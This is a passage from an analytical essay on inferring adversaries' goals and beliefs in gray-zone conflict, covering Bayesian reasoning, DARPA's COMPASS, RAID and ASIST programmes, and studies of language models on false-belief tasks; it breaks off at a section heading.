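In August 2025, a statistician who had served as an intelligence officer with US special operations units argued that counterterrorism forces should invest in probabilistic reasoning and well-kept data before generative AI. He explained that a language model produces likely words and can give a wrong answer in confident language when a question resembles a more common one. Its output doesn't show that a ten-word continuation is much less certain than a one-word one. Planners also learn by making plans, and they lose that practice when a machine writes the plan. His team had trained a model to find buildings and road junctions in satellite images, and a version that relied on European data would have performed terribly in North Africa.

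Several of the later results support him. A regression with eleven well-chosen features beat two language models at forecasting, and carefully coded records turned mediocre event classifiers into good ones. But one of those classifiers was a language model, a version of Llama trained on ACLED's records. Sound data made generative AI more useful in that case, so an agency may not have to choose between sound data and generative AI.

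He was only partly right about uncertainty. A user can ask a language model for a probability and compare many of its answers with what happened. But the probabilities may contain little information. Nemkova and Indukuri corrected their model's stated confidence against known outcomes and calculated the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, where lower is better. The score was about 0.166, with or without self-checking. Someone who predicted a 21 percent chance of escalation every time would have scored 0.21 × 0.79, which is also about 0.166.

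Probabilistic reasoning has the same need for local knowledge. Suppose that of every 100 armed gatherings in the valley, 60 are weddings, 30 are funerals and 10 are musters, and that the drone sees no women or children. An outsider might think this would happen at 10 percent of weddings, 30 percent of funerals and 90 percent of musters. By Bayes's rule, the chance of a muster is

9 / (6 + 9 + 9) ≈ 38 percent.

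A resident knows that women and children there usually gather indoors, so that the courtyard would look the same at 80 percent of weddings and funerals. The chance of a muster is then

9 / (48 + 24 + 9) ≈ 11 percent.

Both calculations are correct, but only the resident's uses the right numbers. A language model could suggest such numbers where nobody has collected any, but it would rely on what people have written about the region, which may be almost nothing for a remote valley.

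The calculation does help decide where to look next. In another project, the statistician's team sent drones to the places they were least sure about instead of the most threatening ones, and so mapped nuclear contamination faster. Counting rifles in the courtyard for another hour would add little. Checking the graveyard for a newly dug grave could settle whether it is a funeral, and phoning someone in the next village might resolve any remaining doubt.

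## Inferring an adversary's goals: the COMPASS programme

Analysts can't expect a militia commander to give an honest account of his orders, so they have to infer his goals from what his forces do. In 2018 DARPA started a program to help them, Collection and Monitoring via Planning for Active Situational Scenarios (COMPASS). Its software was supposed to estimate what an adversary wanted and to recommend probes, which are actions meant to draw a revealing response, such as sending a patrol ship toward a group of boats to see whether they leave.

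### Reasoning backward from actions

An actor's intent is its goal together with its strategy for pursuing that goal. Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory that tested the COMPASS software, needed definitions precise enough to score the software against. *The Grey Zone Test Range Integrated Urban Simulation Environment* (Kelic, Beyeler and colleagues, 2020) defines a goal as a state of affairs that an agent tries to create through its actions, and a strategy as the set of rules that describe how the agent acts to achieve it. For example, a militia's goal might be to keep Philippine boats away from a reef, and part of its strategy might be to crowd the reef when no warship is near and leave when one arrives.

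It is usually easier to predict actions from a goal than to find the goal behind some actions. Goal inference therefore starts with a list of possible goals, asks how an actor with each goal would probably behave, and compares the answers with what the actor did. By Bayes's rule,

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal).

P(goal) is the prior, the probability of the goal before anyone has seen the actions. P(actions | goal) is the chance that an actor with that goal would have acted this way. It has to come from somewhere, such as records of past behavior, an expert's estimate or a model of how people choose. A common model is

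P(action | goal) ∝ exp(β × value of the action for that goal),

where β sets how reliably the actor picks the better action. Suppose that for a crew preparing a blockade, staying at the reef is worth 1.4 points more than leaving. If β is 0, the crew chooses at random and stays half the time. If β is 1, it stays 80 percent of the time, and if β is very large, it always stays. An analyst who sets β too high will read too much into a single odd move. A captain who leaves because his engine is overheating will look like a man with no interest in a blockade.

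The method can only compare listed goals. If the real goal is missing, the method assigns its probability to listed goals that predict similar actions. The actor's beliefs matter too, since a crew that leaves because it wrongly expects a boarding party reveals little about its goal.

Some goals are also too large to infer from the available evidence. Kelic and colleagues give the example of an adversary that installs a friendly government in one city as a step toward dominating the world. Observers in the city could discover that the adversary wanted a friendly government, but they would find no evidence there of the larger goal.

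### How much a probe can reveal

Suppose militia boats have gathered at a reef, and analysts think there is a 20 percent chance that they are preparing a blockade and an 80 percent chance that this is routine pressure. The analysts consider sending a patrol ship. They expect the boats to withdraw with probability 0.2 if a blockade is coming, because their commanders would want to hold the position, and with probability 0.7 if the pressure is routine. The overall chance of a withdrawal is

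0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.60.

The two possible results would change the estimate as follows:

P(blockade | boats withdraw) = 0.04 / 0.60 ≈ 7 percent

P(blockade | boats stay) = 0.16 / 0.40 = 40 percent.

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. For a question with two possible answers, one of which has probability p, the uncertainty is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

Entropy is 1 bit when the two answers are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. The analysts start with 0.72 bits. After the patrol, they would have 0.35 bits if the boats withdrew and 0.97 bits if they stayed, which averages 0.60 bits when each result is weighted by its probability. The patrol's expected information gain is therefore about 0.12 bits, or a sixth of the initial uncertainty.

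If the boats stay, the analysts become less certain, because 40 percent is closer to an even chance than 20 percent. That result could still be useful, since they would learn that their earlier confidence was misplaced.

Information gain also doesn't measure whether a probe helps anyone decide. Suppose a commander would resupply an outpost near the reef if the chance of a blockade was above 30 percent. He would act if the patrol's result put the chance at 40 percent but not if it put it at 7 percent, so the result would change his decision. A commander who would act only above 50 percent would do nothing after either result, so he has no reason to send the ship.

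All of this assumes that the militia behaves differently depending on its goal. If its commanders expect a probe, they can order crews preparing a blockade to withdraw just as often as crews on routine duty. Both probabilities of withdrawal are then 0.7, so the estimate stays at 20 percent whatever the boats do, and the information gain is zero. The result is worse if the analysts don't know about the order, because they will still use the old figure of 0.2, and a withdrawal will lower their estimate to 7 percent when the true chance is still 20 percent. The militia can't use this deception and hold a reef at the same time, because its boats would have to keep withdrawing.

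*Toward a Research Agenda in Adversarial Reasoning* (Kott and Ownby, 2015) suggests ways to look for deception. One is to ask which explanation would help the enemy most if analysts believed it. A commander preparing a blockade would want analysts to think he was only applying routine pressure, so they should give less weight to signs of routine pressure that he could easily stage. Another is to look for unexplained differences between what analysts expected and what they see. Kott and Ownby also worried that an enemy could use a pattern-recognition system to deceive its users.

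### RAID and the urban battlefield

DARPA had already tried to predict an enemy's behavior in a simpler setting, infantry fighting insurgents in a city. The program, Real-time Adversarial Intelligence and Decision-making (RAID), ran from 2004 to 2008, according to *Kinetic and Cyber* (2015). *Reading the Mind of the Enemy* (Ownby and Kott, 2006) describes two experiments from 2005 that used an Army combat simulator. Experienced wargamers controlled 20 three-man insurgent teams against a commander who led 18 teams of soldiers and five armored vehicles. The soldiers' missions included defending buildings and rescuing the crew of a downed aircraft.

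The same commander played each scenario twice, several days apart. In one game, four experienced staff members predicted the insurgents' moves for him, and in the other the software did. The insurgent players weren't told which they were facing and couldn't tell afterward. The commander scored higher with the software in 11 of the 18 pairs of games, and his average score was also higher with it. The software predicted the insurgents' future positions more accurately than the staff did.

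If the software and the staff were equally good, the software would still win at least 11 of 18 pairs about 24 percent of the time, so the result is weak evidence that the software was better. However, DARPA had asked only that it match four experienced people.

The experiments left out most of what makes gray-zone conflict hard. Both sides knew the location, strength and movement of every force, and the software looked only 30 minutes ahead. DARPA planned to cut the initial information to about 25 percent in later phases. Even then, the commander would know that he was in a battle and who the enemy was, whereas a gray-zone analyst may have to look months ahead without knowing whether there is a conflict or who the adversary is.

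### The design of COMPASS

DARPA announced COMPASS in March 2018. Fotis Barlos, the program's manager, explained in DARPA's *Making Gray-Zone Activity more Black and White* (2018) that signals in the gray zone are often too weak to support a conclusion and that adversaries may plant some of them. COMPASS's software would first estimate what the adversary was trying to do, and then where, when and how it would act. Barlos wanted to use game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. The software would repeatedly start from a possible action and work out how the adversary, given its priorities, might respond.

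COMPASS differed from most intelligence software in its emphasis on probes. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification* (2019), a budget document, contrasts the program's "active sensing" with passive data collection. The program was previously called Cognitive Maneuver. Its budget was about $10.5 million for fiscal year 2019, and DARPA requested about $19.2 million for 2020.

*Human / Machine partnership in complex situations*, a set of slides by Barlos (2019), showed how the software would represent a hidden campaign. The adversary's goal was one state of the environment, and a strategy was a chain of states and actions leading to it, with alternative routes in case one failed. Each state had its own tactics, represented as a pattern of actors, places, events and relationships. If the goal was to interfere with an election, one route might be to bribe local officials and another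 to cut the power on polling day.

The software displayed its estimates as a graph connecting goals, smaller goals, actions and the signs of each action. Analysts could change the probabilities, give some actors more weight or add their own hypotheses, and the software would account for the changes. It would then choose probes for "minimum cost and maximum information gain". These two aims often conflict, so someone has to decide how much risk to accept for a given amount of information.

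### A simulated city

Testing such software requires cases in which the adversary's true goal is known, and in real gray-zone campaigns it rarely is. Sandia therefore built a simulated city, COMPASSville, with about half a million people. Kelic and colleagues placed it at the location of Hargeisa, the capital of Somaliland, a breakaway region of Somalia. They changed the roads, services and economy so that the teams could not rely on knowledge of the real city.

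Four linked models represented electric power, food, fuel and transportation. Other models represented the moods of poorer and better-off residents in each neighborhood. A disruption could therefore spread in ways that hid its cause. People who worried about fuel bought more of it, which made the shortage worse. Diesel generators could then run dry and cause power cuts. A team that saw a neighborhood lose power had to consider sabotage, panic buying and ordinary breakdowns as possible causes.

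The power grid had 2,055 components that could fail by chance. If each failed about once every four years, a rate that Kelic and colleagues mention, the city would have about ten such failures a week.

Sandia wrote two scripts, each covering a year, to train and evaluate the teams. In the first, China wants land in Somaliland for a naval base and tries to make the local government depend on its support. Somalia tries to prevent Somaliland's independence, Russia pursues its own interests, and the armed group al-Shabaab exploits the disorder. In the second, China has its base and hides its discovery of beryllium, a valuable metal. The local government finds out and cancels the mining agreement, so China tries to punish the government and win it back. Somalia and al-Shabaab both try to disrupt the mining, while Russia and the United States each want the land for their own companies.

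The teams received news headlines, trending topics on social media, security bulletins and opinion polls. Sandia mixed in irrelevant events, such as concerts and sandstorms, and misleading clues that it called "tease" information. Some of these drew attention away from the real story, while others reinforced it. Sandia also converted the text into event records, using an extended version of the CAMEO codes.

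Four teams built competing software. They could use probes to watch or guard a building, survey a neighborhood, set a trap for hackers or order a police patrol. They could also break equipment, remove supplies, or launch cyberattacks and media campaigns, although those options were mainly for the scripted adversaries. Sandia therefore used "probe" broadly, to include simple observation as well as actions intended to provoke a response.

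### Scoring a guess about a goal

To score the teams, Kelic and colleagues reduced tens of thousands of variables to a few conditions that an adversary might care about. They divided each condition into a few levels and marked whether the adversary wanted each combination of levels.

Suppose there are three conditions: public support for the government (low, medium or high), American recognition of independence (yes or no), and economic growth (low, medium or high). This gives 18 combinations. An adversary who wants low support and no recognition, and doesn't care about growth, would be satisfied by 3 of them. A team that guesses only that he wants low support will mark 6 combinations, including the right 3. Its recall is 100 percent because it has found everything the adversary wants. Its precision is 50 percent because only 3 of the 6 are right, and its accuracy is 83 percent because it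 has classified 15 of the 18 combinations correctly.

A team could give several guesses, each with a probability, and Sandia scored every one. Sandia scored strategies similarly, by checking which actors a team had connected with which "lines of effort" (sets of related tasks, such as a campaign to weaken confidence in the power supply). It also planned to measure whether the scores improved over the year and after each probe.

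### What the test found

By the last part of the simulated year, three of the four teams had met the numerical criteria for accuracy and precision, and for recall on at least one kind of hypothesis. The fourth team had produced high-scoring hypotheses earlier, but its final estimates missed some of the criteria. Kelic and colleagues don't give the scores or the thresholds, so outsiders can't tell how demanding the criteria were.

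The other two findings make the success look less impressive. The probes generally did not improve the teams' hypotheses, and neither did watching the city for longer, although recall rose over the year for some of the systems. A system that learns an adversary's goal from the adversary's actions should do better after observing them for a year than for a week.

Kelic and colleagues attribute the result on probes partly to the teams having very little time to learn the simulator's rules for probing and how the city responded. This left the teams little basis for interpreting the responses. They argue that the result doesn't count against probing in general, but point out that the software did not detect that its probes were uninformative. Ideally, a system that chooses probes by expected information gain would have detected this and stopped.

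The adversaries' scripts may also have been a problem. Kelic and colleagues list "dynamic adversaries" as a possible extension of the simulator, and the evaluation didn't use the simulator's option for chance events and chains of events. The adversaries therefore seem to have followed the same plan whatever the teams did. A team could catch a saboteur by watching a substation or stop him by guarding it, but it probably couldn't make him change his plan in a revealing way. If so, the test provided little evidence about probes like the patrol at the reef, whose value depends entirely on how the adversary reacts.

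Kelic and colleagues offer two possible explanations for why further observation mostly didn't help. One is that the teams' software may have given too much weight to the background information they had all received about each adversary and its usual lines of effort, so new evidence hardly changed its conclusions. Suppose the software gave a line of effort a 1 percent chance at the start, and each new clue was twice as likely to appear if that line of effort was real than if it wasn't. It would take seven such clues to raise the estimate above 50 percent, and a misleading clue of the same strength would cancel one of them. Researchers could test this explanation by checking whether the probabilities changed during the year, even if the scores didn't.

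The other possibility is that the simulated city didn't contain enough information to identify the right answer. In the second script, an attack on the mine would fit both Somalia's aims and al-Shabaab's. If two adversaries would act the same way, no amount of computing can tell them apart. Sandia had designed the simulator to contain all the information needed, so this would be a flaw in the test, but a realistic one, because the evidence in a real dispute may also be insufficient.

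The teams may have scored well mainly because they started with a good briefing. Scoring a forecast based only on that briefing would show whether this is so, but Kelic and colleagues don't report one. Without that comparison, the test shows that the software could describe an adversary's intent well in a setting its developers had been told a lot about, but gives little reason to think the software inferred that intent from the adversary's behavior.

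### The trial at Indo-Pacific Command

DARPA (2020) reported that staff at US Indo-Pacific Command in Hawaii spent three days in December 2019 trying COMPASS prototypes from Raytheon BBN Technologies, Systems & Technology Research, and Lockheed Martin. The participants saw ten simulated days of events involving four actors: a state, its proxy, a terrorist group and a background actor. They had to identify each actor's lines of effort in as few of those days as possible.

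Sandia built the exercise from the command's own training material, and the command chose the storylines that the software should be able to interpret. Kelic and colleagues explain that one actor used very consistent tactics and was easy to detect, another was subtler, a third required some inference, and the fourth did very little. This version of the simulator left out the models of infrastructure, residents and social media, so most of the probes in the simulated city would have had nothing to act on.

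In its account of the trial, DARPA doesn't say how many days the participants needed or how often they were right. It also doesn't mention a comparison group of analysts working without the software, such as the RAID experiments had included. Barlos said analysts were already very good at reading reports and working out what was happening, but it was hard to connect each new event with what they had seen days before. A tool that made those connections could save time even if its inferences were no better than theirs. Colonel Joseph Musacchia, a division chief at the command, said COMPASS had the "potential to be an extremely useful tool".

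Such praise is weak evidence of accuracy, as an older planning program called CADET illustrates. Kott and Ownby describe an experiment in which nine officers graded battle plans without knowing which came from CADET and which from Army staffs. CADET's plans averaged 4.2 out of 10 and the staffs' plans 4.4. CADET filled in details around events that a person had already specified and did not look ahead, yet its plans seemed to anticipate the enemy several moves in advance. Kott and Ownby call this apparent foresight "largely an illusion".

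After the trial, DARPA said it was working with the command to make prototypes available for tests with real data. DARPA now lists the program as complete, without giving the results of any such tests or saying whether a military unit adopted the software.

In 2025 DARPA reused the COMPASS name for an unrelated effort, Critical Orientation of Mathematics to Produce Advancements in Science and Security. It offered researchers up to $300,000 for a year's work on new mathematical ways to formulate defense problems. One talk listed in DARPA's *COMPASS Workshop Agenda* (2025) is still relevant to probing. Jorge Poveda, an engineer at the University of California, San Diego, discussed players who learn how to act in a game by making small experimental changes and watching what happens. An opponent who discovers the pattern of those experiments can adjust his own behavior to teach the player a false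 model of the game while everything appears normal. A navy that probed a reef on the first Monday of every month would run a similar risk.

### Roff's objections

In May 2018, while DARPA was still recruiting teams, Roff (2018) raised four objections to the program in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, about its assumption that actors are rational, the amount of computation, the data and models, and the computing infrastructure. The later test provides evidence on some of these objections.

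In its call for proposals, DARPA assumed that actors were rational and excluded theories of human judgment, bias and irrationality. Roff replied that game theorists themselves allow for limited rationality and imperfect information. One person's rational choice may look irrational to another, and software designed for purely rational actors could miss a new strategy.

This is a good criticism of DARPA's wording but a weaker objection to goal inference as a method. The formula with β allows for actors who often make mistakes, and Sandia defined a strategy as the rules an actor follows, whether or not they are the best ones. Kott and Ownby, writing about RAID, had already accepted that culture, doctrine and psychology can make an enemy's most likely move very different from its best one. *Gray Zone Challenge* (Elder and Levis, 2017) instead models how political, security, social and economic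 trends affect the decisions of particular actors.

Roff's concern about new strategies is harder to answer. The program supplied a library of possible strategies, built from lines of effort the designers had thought of, for teams that didn't create their own. The test therefore couldn't show whether the software would recognize a strategy that nobody had put in a library.

Roff argued that there would be too many possible states and actions to compute in a useful time, unless the designers simplified the problem so much that the answers became useless. The number of possible goals does grow very quickly. In the example with 18 combinations of conditions, the adversary could want any non-empty set of them, giving 262,143 possible goals. Adding two more conditions with three levels each gives 162 combinations and about 6 × 10⁴⁸ possible goals.

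A program that produces approximate answers can work even when the number of possibilities is very large. Ownby and Kott put the complexity of RAID's battles at 10 to the power of 10,700, yet the software took about two minutes on average to make a prediction. The COMPASS teams also managed to compute their estimates. But Sandia had reduced the city to a few conditions with a few levels each, the kind of simplification Roff expected. The accuracy scores can't show whether the answers would still have been useful to a commander.

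The objection about data and models has held up best. Roff doubted that software trained on standard English could handle social media or other languages, and warned that a model that weighted its variables wrongly would produce biased results. She cited the example of COMPAS, an unrelated program with a similar name that American courts used to predict reoffending. Critics accused it of racial bias because it wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk twice as often as white ones.

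The teams worked from coded records, so the test avoided the language problem. Language models have since reduced that problem for widely used languages, but less so for languages with little written text. But one of Sandia's explanations for the lack of learning was that the software relied too heavily on its background information, which is very close to Roff's point about wrong weights. Roff also thought the program would need more prior knowledge about adversaries than it could obtain. Sandia gave the teams that knowledge at the start, and their good scores may have depended on it.

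Roff noted that COMPASS would need facilities for both classified and unclassified data and might use commercial cloud services. Nothing in Sandia's findings suggests that a lack of computing power held the teams back. Some commercial cloud providers also held large amounts of personal information from social media, which raised legal and ethical questions about privacy and surveillance. The test provides no evidence on these questions because the city's residents were imaginary. The privacy problem would appear as soon as the software used real people's messages, and a more accurate system would probably make it worse by giving users a reason to collect more of them.

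### Probes that provoke

Probing is also more likely than passive observation to provoke a reaction that makes the situation worse. Sandia instructed the teams to find probes that clarified an adversary's goals "without provoking unwanted reactions". But the measures that Kelic and colleagues describe cover the quality of estimates, the information gained and the time it took, not provocation. Adversaries who follow a fixed script can't be provoked anyway. The test therefore couldn't show whether the software would have recommended something dangerous.

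A probe can also change the goal it is meant to reveal. Suppose that when the militia intends only routine pressure, there is a 5 percent chance that the arrival of a patrol ship convinces its commanders that the other side is about to seize the reef, and they decide on a blockade. Since routine pressure had a probability of 80 percent, the patrol raises the overall chance of a blockade from 20 to 24 percent. The analysts might then see the boats stay and conclude that the militia had planned a blockade all along.

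The adversary will also be making inferences, and may see a naval patrol meant to reveal its goals as preparation for an attack. Some of the probes in Sandia's simulator, such as cyberattacks and media campaigns, would be gray-zone acts if a government used them in another country. They could also harm people there who are uninvolved in the dispute.

It therefore makes sense to look first for information that doesn't require a confrontation. Suppose analysts can watch a mainland fuel depot by satellite and would see unusually heavy loading with probability 0.6 before a blockade and 0.1 during routine pressure. Seeing heavy loading would raise the estimated probability of a blockade from 20 to 60 percent, and not seeing it would lower the estimate to 10 percent. The expected information gain is about 0.15 bits, more than the patrol would provide, and no ship has to go near the reef. The militia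 could still stage or hide the loading if its commanders knew they were being watched, but moving that much fuel for show would be expensive.

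## Machine models of what people believe

Software that infers goals from actions, as COMPASS tried to do, can get those goals badly wrong if it misjudges what an actor believes. A fishing captain who holds his position near an armed ship may want a clash, or he may not know that the ship is armed.

### Why goals depend on beliefs

Theory of mind is the ability to represent what others believe, want and intend, including beliefs that are false. *A Causal Model of Theory of Mind in Conflict for Artificial Intelligence* (Gurney, 2026) describes the Sally-Anne task, which psychologists often use to test this ability. A child watches a doll called Sally put a marble in her basket and leave the room. While Sally is away, another doll, Anne, moves the marble to a box. The child must then say where Sally will look for it. The right answer is the basket, because Sally falsely believes the marble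 is still there. If nobody had moved the marble, a child could answer correctly without thinking about Sally's beliefs.

The captain poses a similar problem. Before the encounter, an observer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that he wants a clash. A captain who wants one stays with probability 0.9. A captain who wants to avoid one stays with probability 0.1 if he knows the ship is armed and 0.8 if he doesn't. If the observer assumes that he knows, then

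P(wants a clash | stays) = 0.1 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 50 percent.

A second observer allows a 30 percent chance that the captain doesn't know. A captain avoiding a clash would then stay with probability 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.31, so

P(wants a clash | stays) = 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.9 × 0.31) ≈ 24 percent.

The first observer doubled the apparent danger by assuming that the captain knows what he himself knows. Psychologists call this mistake the curse of knowledge, and it also affects the Sally-Anne task. Gurney cites an experiment in which three-year-olds did about as well as older children once researchers removed the curse of knowledge from the task. Some of the children who fail may therefore understand false beliefs but have trouble setting aside what they know themselves.

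A nested belief is a belief about someone else's belief. A captain may know that a nearby ship is armed but stay where he is because he thinks its crew believe he is an ordinary fisherman. A maritime militia relies on such beliefs whenever it expects a navy to hold back because the navy is unsure who is on the militia's boats.

### Formal models of other minds

The belief-desire-intention approach grew out of the philosopher Michael Bratman's work on planning in the 1980s. Such a program keeps separate records of what an agent believes, what it wants, and which plan it has committed to. At each step it updates the beliefs, checks whether the current plan still makes sense, and either continues or picks another plan from a library. To interpret the captain's behavior, the software searches for beliefs and desires that would have led him to a plan that involves staying. Analysts can inspect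 every step, but someone has to write the library. The basic version also treats each belief as either present or absent, so it can't represent a 30 percent chance that the captain is unaware of the guns.

Bayesian theory of mind uses probabilities instead. It extends goal inference to cover beliefs as well:

P(belief, goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | belief, goal) × P(belief, goal).

For the captain, this gives a probability for each explanation and not only for each goal.

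| Explanation | Probability before | Chance of staying | Probability after he stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| He wants a clash | 10% | 0.9 | 24% |
| He wants to avoid one and knows the ship is armed | 63% | 0.1 | 17% |
| He wants to avoid one and doesn't know | 27% | 0.8 | 59% |

He most likely doesn't know, which suggests telling him by radio. If he understands the warning and stays anyway, the chance that he wants a clash is 74 percent, based on the same figures. This assumes he makes a new decision after the warning, but a captain with a broken engine would stay regardless of the warning.

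Some planners also model the other side's planning. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) describes a decision-maker who can't see everything that matters. The decision-maker assigns a probability to each possible state of the world, updates these probabilities after every observation, and chooses the action with the highest expected long-run reward. An interactive POMDP includes the other party's beliefs and way of planning in the state. The ship's planner would hold several models of the captain, each of which could contain models of the ship. With ten models at every level, three levels produce 1,000 combinations, so designers have to limit the depth of nesting.

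More levels of reasoning about other minds don't always help. Gurney cites simulated negotiations in which reasoning about what others think you think helped in unpredictable settings but did harm in simple ones, where it wasted effort and could lead to a false conclusion if it stopped at the wrong level. He proposes that a machine should model other minds only when the parties have different information and the machine either can't calculate a good answer directly or seems badly matched with its opponent. Most gray-zone disputes would meet the first condition, since hiding information is a large part of their purpose. His model has not yet been tested in simulation.

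Researchers have also trained neural networks to predict behavior without giving them a formula for beliefs. *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018) describes a network trained on the movements of simulated agents, which crossed a small grid to reach objects they preferred. Sometimes the experimenters swapped the objects out of an agent's sight, to test whether the network had learned to predict that the agent would keep acting on its outdated belief. This is far easier than inferring what a real captain believes, because the programmers wrote the agents and knew exactly what each one could see.

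### Language models and false-belief tests

Developers don't usually build any of these designs into large language models, so tests are the main way to find out how well a model reasons about beliefs. A model might pass the Sally-Anne task because its training data contains many versions of the story. To rule this out, Michal Kosinski had an assistant who didn't know the hypothesis write 40 new false-belief tasks. GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do, according to the summary in *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026).

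*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan et al., 2024) compared several models with 1,907 people on a wider set of tests. GPT-4 did as well as people or better at recognizing false beliefs, hints and misdirection, but worse at recognizing a faux pas, where someone says something hurtful without knowing it. Further tests suggested that GPT-4 could infer that the speaker didn't know, but was reluctant to commit to that conclusion. A Llama model outscored people on the faux pas test, possibly only because it tended to assume that speakers didn't know. An analyst's assistant with that tendency would too often conclude that captains had caused harm unknowingly.

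Tomer Ullman showed in 2023 that such successes could be fragile. In a classic task, someone finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and forms a false belief about what is inside. Ullman made the bag transparent, so the person could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 often passed the original version, but in the new one it still answered that the person believed the bag held chocolate. *Understanding Large Language Models* also describes later work that traced many such errors to gaps in the models' knowledge of the world. If a model fails to infer that people can see through a transparent bag, it will get the person's belief wrong even if it reasons well about beliefs. For the captain, the equivalent gap would be not knowing whether someone on a low wooden boat can see a gun on a ship's deck.

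Newer models largely pass the basic test. *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports 1,350 trials of a task designed to reveal the curse of knowledge, in which models gave the probability that a character would look in each container. GPT-5 gave almost 100 percent to the container where the character believed the object was, even when the model had information about its real location. The older GPT-4o was erratic, giving that container 43 percent in one condition and about 77 percent in others. GPT-5's answers are right for the puzzle, but a forecast of real behavior should be less certain, since people forget, change their minds and look in odd places.

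*Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) examines how Qwen2.5-14B and, in less detail, Gemma-2-27B solve these tasks internally. One group of components in the middle of the network tracked whether a representation differed from the current state of the world. Another group, in later layers, retrieved the answer. The first group also responded to a photograph that no longer matched the scene and to tasks that used no natural language, so it wasn't specific to minds. Sahin and colleagues leave open whether the models have additional machinery specific to beliefs.

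A general mechanism for detecting outdated information, whether in a belief or a photograph, isn't a defect if it gives the right answers. But a person, unlike a photograph, has desires and acts on them, so detecting that a belief is out of date is only part of predicting what the person will do.

### From beliefs to actions

*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tested these abilities separately. In one of its 1,147 stories, a can of Pringles contains moldy chips, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model has to say whether Mary knows about the mold, whether she will pay or report it, and, given that she paid, whether that was reasonable. The stories avoid words such as "sees" and "thinks", which might prompt a model to consider beliefs.

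The strongest models answered more than 95 percent of the questions about awareness correctly, but models including GPT-4o and GPT-5 did at least 30 percent worse at predicting Mary's next action. GPT-4o-mini scored 93 percent on awareness, 41 percent on behavior and 22 percent on judging whether the behavior was reasonable. Guessing between two possible answers would score about 50 percent, so the model was making a consistent mistake. It usually predicted that people would act on information they didn't have. The best result on behavior, 84 percent, came from o1-preview, which works through a problem at length before answering.

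A model with this fault could correctly label the captain as unaware of the guns and still predict that he will leave. If he stayed, it would classify his behavior as a sign of hostility. Asking a model what someone believes is therefore a poor test of whether it can use that belief to predict what that person will do.

*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) examines whether models lack this ability or just fail to use it. In its version of the SimpleToM test, Llama-3.1-8B got 99.4 percent of the awareness questions right but only 28.9 percent of the behavior questions. Reminding the model of the character's mental state raised its behavior score to 63.2 percent, and also training it briefly on a related question before each test raised the score to 69.7 percent. Much of the failure could therefore be corrected without making the model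 more capable.

The improvement didn't always carry over to other questions. When Saxena and colleagues instead showed Llama a related question with its answer, the model's accuracy rose to 66 percent on behavior but fell from 26.2 to 14 percent on judging that behavior. All three models in the study also had trouble with beliefs that change over time. On a test with seven or eight possible answers per question, GPT-oss-20B scored 13 percent, about the same as guessing, and no form of help raised this above 14.4 percent. Changing beliefs matter a great deal in a standoff that lasts for weeks, since a crew may hear a warning, doubt it and later see it confirmed.

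These were small models, and neither study tested the strongest models of late 2026, which may have narrowed the gap further. Either way, an analyst can easily apply the remedy by first asking a model to list what the captain knows and how he would have learned it, and then asking what he will do. But if the list is wrong, it will reinforce the mistake.

### Inferring teammates' beliefs in ASIST

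DARPA's Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams (ASIST) program studied beliefs among people who were cooperating. In DARPA (2019), program manager Joshua Elliott argued that people infer their teammates' beliefs and goals, and that machines have to do the same to be useful partners. According to DARPA's *ASIST*, the agents were supposed to infer what their human partners knew, predict what they would need and offer suitable help. Teams are also convenient for testing belief inference, because experimenters can give one member a false belief and know who has it.

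*Evaluating Artificial Social Intelligence in an Urban Search and Rescue Task Environment* (Freeman, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes such an experiment with 64 teams of three people. The teams searched a collapsed building in the video game Minecraft for injured victims and could leave numbered blocks near doors as signals. Two players learned that block 1 meant "no victim here" and block 2 meant "regular victim here". The third player's instructions reversed the two meanings, and nobody told the players that their instructions might differ. Six research groups built agents that had to work out who had the reversed instructions. As in a Sally-Anne test, the agents also had to predict whether that player would enter a room that a teammate had marked.

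The agents generally did better than guessing, but human observers beat them on all four measures. The agents were furthest behind people at inferring false beliefs and predicting the actions that followed from them, and came closer at predicting a team's final score. The comparison wasn't quite equal, because the observers watched video and heard the players talk, while the agents worked mainly from the game's data. The task of inferring which map a player had received was one where the agents didn't improve as a mission went on. Players often ignored their maps, so their behavior may have contained few clues.

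The University of Arizona's agent, ToMCAT, used Bayesian methods. *Probabilistic Modeling of Human Teams to Infer False Beliefs* (Soares, Pyarelal and Barnard, 2023) explains that the agent recorded every second whether a victim was in a player's view and whether the player placed a block. Each player starts with a one-in-three chance of having the reversed list. If a player near a victim places block 2 with probability 0.8 when he has the normal list and 0.2 when he has the reversed one, the estimated chance that he has the reversed list falls to 11 percent after he places one such block and to 3 percent after a second. ToMCAT also had to estimate which meaning the team as a whole had adopted, since a player with the reversed list might follow his teammates' usage.

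In 52 missions, ToMCAT identified the right player 65 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for guessing. In 12 further missions, it got 41 percent and human observers got 33 percent, a difference of about one mission. ToMCAT made mistakes when players hardly used the blocks or invented their own uses for them. One player used block 2 to mark rooms full of rubble, which made it look as if he had the reversed list. ToMCAT also assumed that players noticed every victim on their screens.

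ToMCAT started with two facts that an intelligence analyst would not have: exactly one player had a false belief, and that belief could take only two forms. The players also weren't trying to mislead it. A militia crew might hold any number of false beliefs about a warship, and might pretend to hold others.

### Whether inferring beliefs improved the teams

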